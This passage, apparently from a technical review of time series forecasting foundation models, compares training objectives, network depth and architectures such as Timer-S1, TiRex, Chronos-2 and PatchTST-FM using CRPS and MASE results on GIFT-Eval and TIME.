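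| Training task | Blocks | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 24 | 0.733 | 0.547 |
| Next token | 40 | 0.738 | 0.556 |
| Multi-token | 24 | 0.729 | 0.515 |
| Multi-token | 40 | 0.719 | 0.506 |
| Serial-token | 24 + 16 | 0.693 | 0.485 |

Next-token prediction comes last, and it is the only training task for which the deeper network did worse than the shallower one. If that holds elsewhere, some of the disappointing results from larger forecasting models may be due to the training task rather than the models' size.

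Timer-S1's lead over multi-token training is less certain. Its score includes all three training stages, and Liu and colleagues don't state whether the other versions had the later two. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with Timer-S1's first-stage score of 0.512, and the deeper multi-token model is better at 0.506. Another result suggests that the other versions did have the later stages. Liu and colleagues also removed the 16 extra blocks from Timer-S1 after the first stage and fed its forecasts back in instead, which gave a CRPS of 0.581. That left a 24-block model that forecasts one patch at a time, much like the one in the table that scored 0.547. The 6% difference between them is close to the 5% that Timer-S1 gained from the later stages, so the model in the table may have had those stages too. But the difference could also arise because training the main blocks alongside the extra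 ones made them worse at working alone.

Some language models have similar extra blocks. During training, these blocks also receive the real tokens that follow, and developers may discard the blocks afterwards. When Liu and colleagues fed their extra blocks real future patches in the same way, the CRPS after pre-training was worse, at 0.545 instead of 0.512. The model has no real future patches when it makes a forecast, so the blocks had learned to rely on input they no longer received.

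### What more blocks added

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of blocks during pre-training:

| Main blocks, with 16 extra | CRPS | Extra blocks, with 24 main | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 1 | 0.553 |
| 8 | 0.524 | 4 | 0.528 |
| 16 | 0.516 | 8 | 0.520 |
| 24 | 0.512 | 16 | 0.512 |
| 32 | 0.512 | 24 | 0.518 |

They read this as support for the scaling law, and error does fall as the network grows to the size they chose. Past that size, error stops falling or rises slightly. A shortage of data could explain the plateau, because the training data didn't grow with the network and Timer-S1 had about 125 readings per parameter, far fewer than the largest Toto 2.0 model.

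The right-hand side of the table also mixes two effects. With one extra block, a pass covers only 32 readings, so a long forecast needs many passes. With 16 extra blocks, a pass covers 272 readings. The improvement may come from serial computation, from feeding back fewer forecasts, or from both.

### Whether forecasts need step-by-step computation

Timer-S1's results by horizon are the strongest evidence for the serial view. On GIFT-Eval's short horizons, its MASE is 0.68, about the same as TimesFM 2.5's and Chronos-2's. On long horizons, where serial computation ought to help, its MASE is 0.71, compared with 0.75 for TimesFM 2.5 and 0.76 for Chronos-2. However, it has no advantage in probabilistic accuracy on long horizons, where all three models have a CRPS of 0.47.

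However, single-pass models have matched or beaten Timer-S1 overall with far fewer parameters. PatchTST-FM, with 260 million parameters, had a CRPS of 0.483, and when Wen and colleagues resampled the test cases, they could not tell which of the two models was better. On the fresh datasets in TIME, PatchTST-FM scored 0.556 and Timer-S1 scored 0.565. TimesFM-3 and Timestral have since done clearly better on GIFT-Eval, and the largest Timestral has one-fortieth as many parameters as Timer-S1.

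The rankings show that a model can reach the top without serial computation, but they can't refute the claim that it helps when everything else is equal, because these models differ in their data. Single-pass models can also be deep. A forecast from the largest Toto 2.0 passes through 48 layers whatever its horizon, while Timer-S1's deepest forecast passes through 40 blocks.

Some series probably need more serial computation than others. The formula for a sine wave gives its value a thousand steps ahead directly. For a chaotic system, there is usually no known shortcut, and a simulation has to go through every state in between. Most of the predictable part of electricity load or shop sales is closer to the sine wave. A good test would be to train serial and single-pass versions of one model on the same data and compare them on both kinds of series.

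### Models that read in both directions

The causal mask is optional too. Chronos-2 and PatchTST-FM are encoder-only models, so each position can use later positions as well as earlier ones. Yao and colleagues found that encoder-only and decoder-only models scaled almost identically on unfamiliar data, which suggested that models would work without the mask, and the released models confirm it. In Wen and colleagues' comparison on TIME, Chronos-2 had the lowest CRPS of any zero-shot model, at 0.549, compared with 0.559 for the decoder-only TimesFM 2.5.

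Encoder-only models have a disadvantage in training. One pass through a causal model trains forecasts from many starting points. In an encoder-only model, later readings change the vectors for earlier ones, so each starting point generally needs its own pass. For Chronos-2, each training example has one context length and one horizon. PatchTST-FM gets several targets from one pass by hiding several blocks, but there are often readings on both sides of a hidden block, which makes filling it in easier than forecasting. PatchTST-FM still forecasts well, so causal attention looks more like an efficient way to train than a requirement for accuracy.

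### Networks without attention

TiRex, in which contiguous patch masking first appeared, is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It processes the series one patch at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. At each patch, learned gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much of the new input it adds. In older networks of this kind, a gate's value was always between 0 and 1. TiRex uses an exponential function instead, which, as Laglil and colleagues explain, makes the network more expressive. With 35 million parameters, TiRex outperformed much larger transformers when it came out, which the abstract of *TiRex* attributes to the model's ability to keep track of a changing state over long horizons.

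Filling in blanks saves less time in TiRex, a recurrent network, than in a transformer. A transformer handles the whole horizon in one pass, but TiRex has to step through the blanks one after another. In that sense it forecasts serially, although it never takes its own forecasts as input.

The fixed memory is an advantage when data arrives continuously. An attention layer compares each new patch with all the earlier ones, so the computation per patch grows with the history, while a recurrent network only updates its memory. *TiRex-2* (2026) trained its model on at most 8,192 steps and then ran it on histories of up to 32 million steps, or about ten years of readings taken every ten seconds.

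### One recipe, several architectures

Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of network design, because the models differ in too many other ways. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, June 2026) compares three designs whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the series: xLSTM (the family TiRex belongs to), Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. All three have a fixed-size memory but differ in how they write to it and erase from it. Hartl and colleagues trained each design at five sizes on the same 47.5 million series and otherwise used the same setup. The table gives the CRPS on GIFT-Eval.

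| Design | 1 million parameters | 4 million | 10 million | 40 million | 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 0.527 | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.485 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.502 |
| Gated DeltaNet, adjusted | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.489 |

Every design improved with each increase in size, so error can fall with scale in a network without attention. The choice of design matters a lot at one million parameters and much less at 80 million, where all but the standard Gated DeltaNet are within about 1% of each other.

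The adjusted version differs only in that parts of its memory can change sign from one step to the next. This helps a network track alternating states, such as whether the number of events so far is odd or even. The change cut the error by 11% at the smallest size and 3% at the largest.

Hartl and colleagues conclude that xLSTM is the strongest design overall. Several of them work at NXAI, the company behind TiRex, and the study used the training setup developed for TiRex, with one learning rate for all designs and sizes. Mamba-2 might have done better with its own settings. The time series test also doesn't include a transformer.

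Wen and colleagues trained four networks of 30 to 37 million parameters with the PatchTST-FM recipe. The transformer had the best CRPS, at 0.509. A bidirectional version of Mamba-2 scored 0.518, as did a network built from simple layers that mix information across time and across features. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring values, did much worse, at 0.555. Each score comes from one training run, so the small gaps may not be reliable.

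Mamba-2 appears in both studies at nearly the same size, and its CRPS is 0.496 in one and 0.518 in the other. That gap is larger than the one between the transformer and Mamba-2 in Wen and colleagues' study. The two versions of Mamba-2 aren't identical, but the data and training setup probably account for much of the gap.

### How much of the recipe is left

The next table compares some of the transformers. The last column counts the passes needed to forecast 1,024 steps.

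| Model | Causal attention over time? | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 1.0 (2025) | yes | 16 |
| TimesFM (2024) | yes | 8 |
| Timer-S1 (2026) | yes | 4 |
| Toto 2.0 (2026) | yes | 1 |
| TimesFM-3 (2026) | yes | 1 |
| Timestral (2026) | yes, except for covariates known in advance | 1 |
| PatchTST-FM (2026) | no | 1 |

Broad pre-training is the part of the language recipe that all of these models keep. When Liu and colleagues skipped this stage for Timer-S1 and trained the same network only on the data for the later stages, its CRPS was 0.541 instead of 0.485. That gap is larger than the difference between serial-token and multi-token training.

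Causal attention is still common, mainly because it makes training efficient. Chronos-2 and PatchTST-FM do about as well without it, and TiRex does well without any attention.

Plain next-token prediction has fared worst. Contiguous patch masking still uses it at the positions where the input is visible, but the newer models also learn to forecast across gaps and no longer build a long forecast one patch at a time. Training for longer horizons improved accuracy in the two experiments that isolate the training task most closely, Wen and colleagues' test of gap lengths and Liu and colleagues' test of objectives. If a time series model still scales or transfers less well than a language model, copying GPT's training objective more closely is therefore unlikely to fix that.
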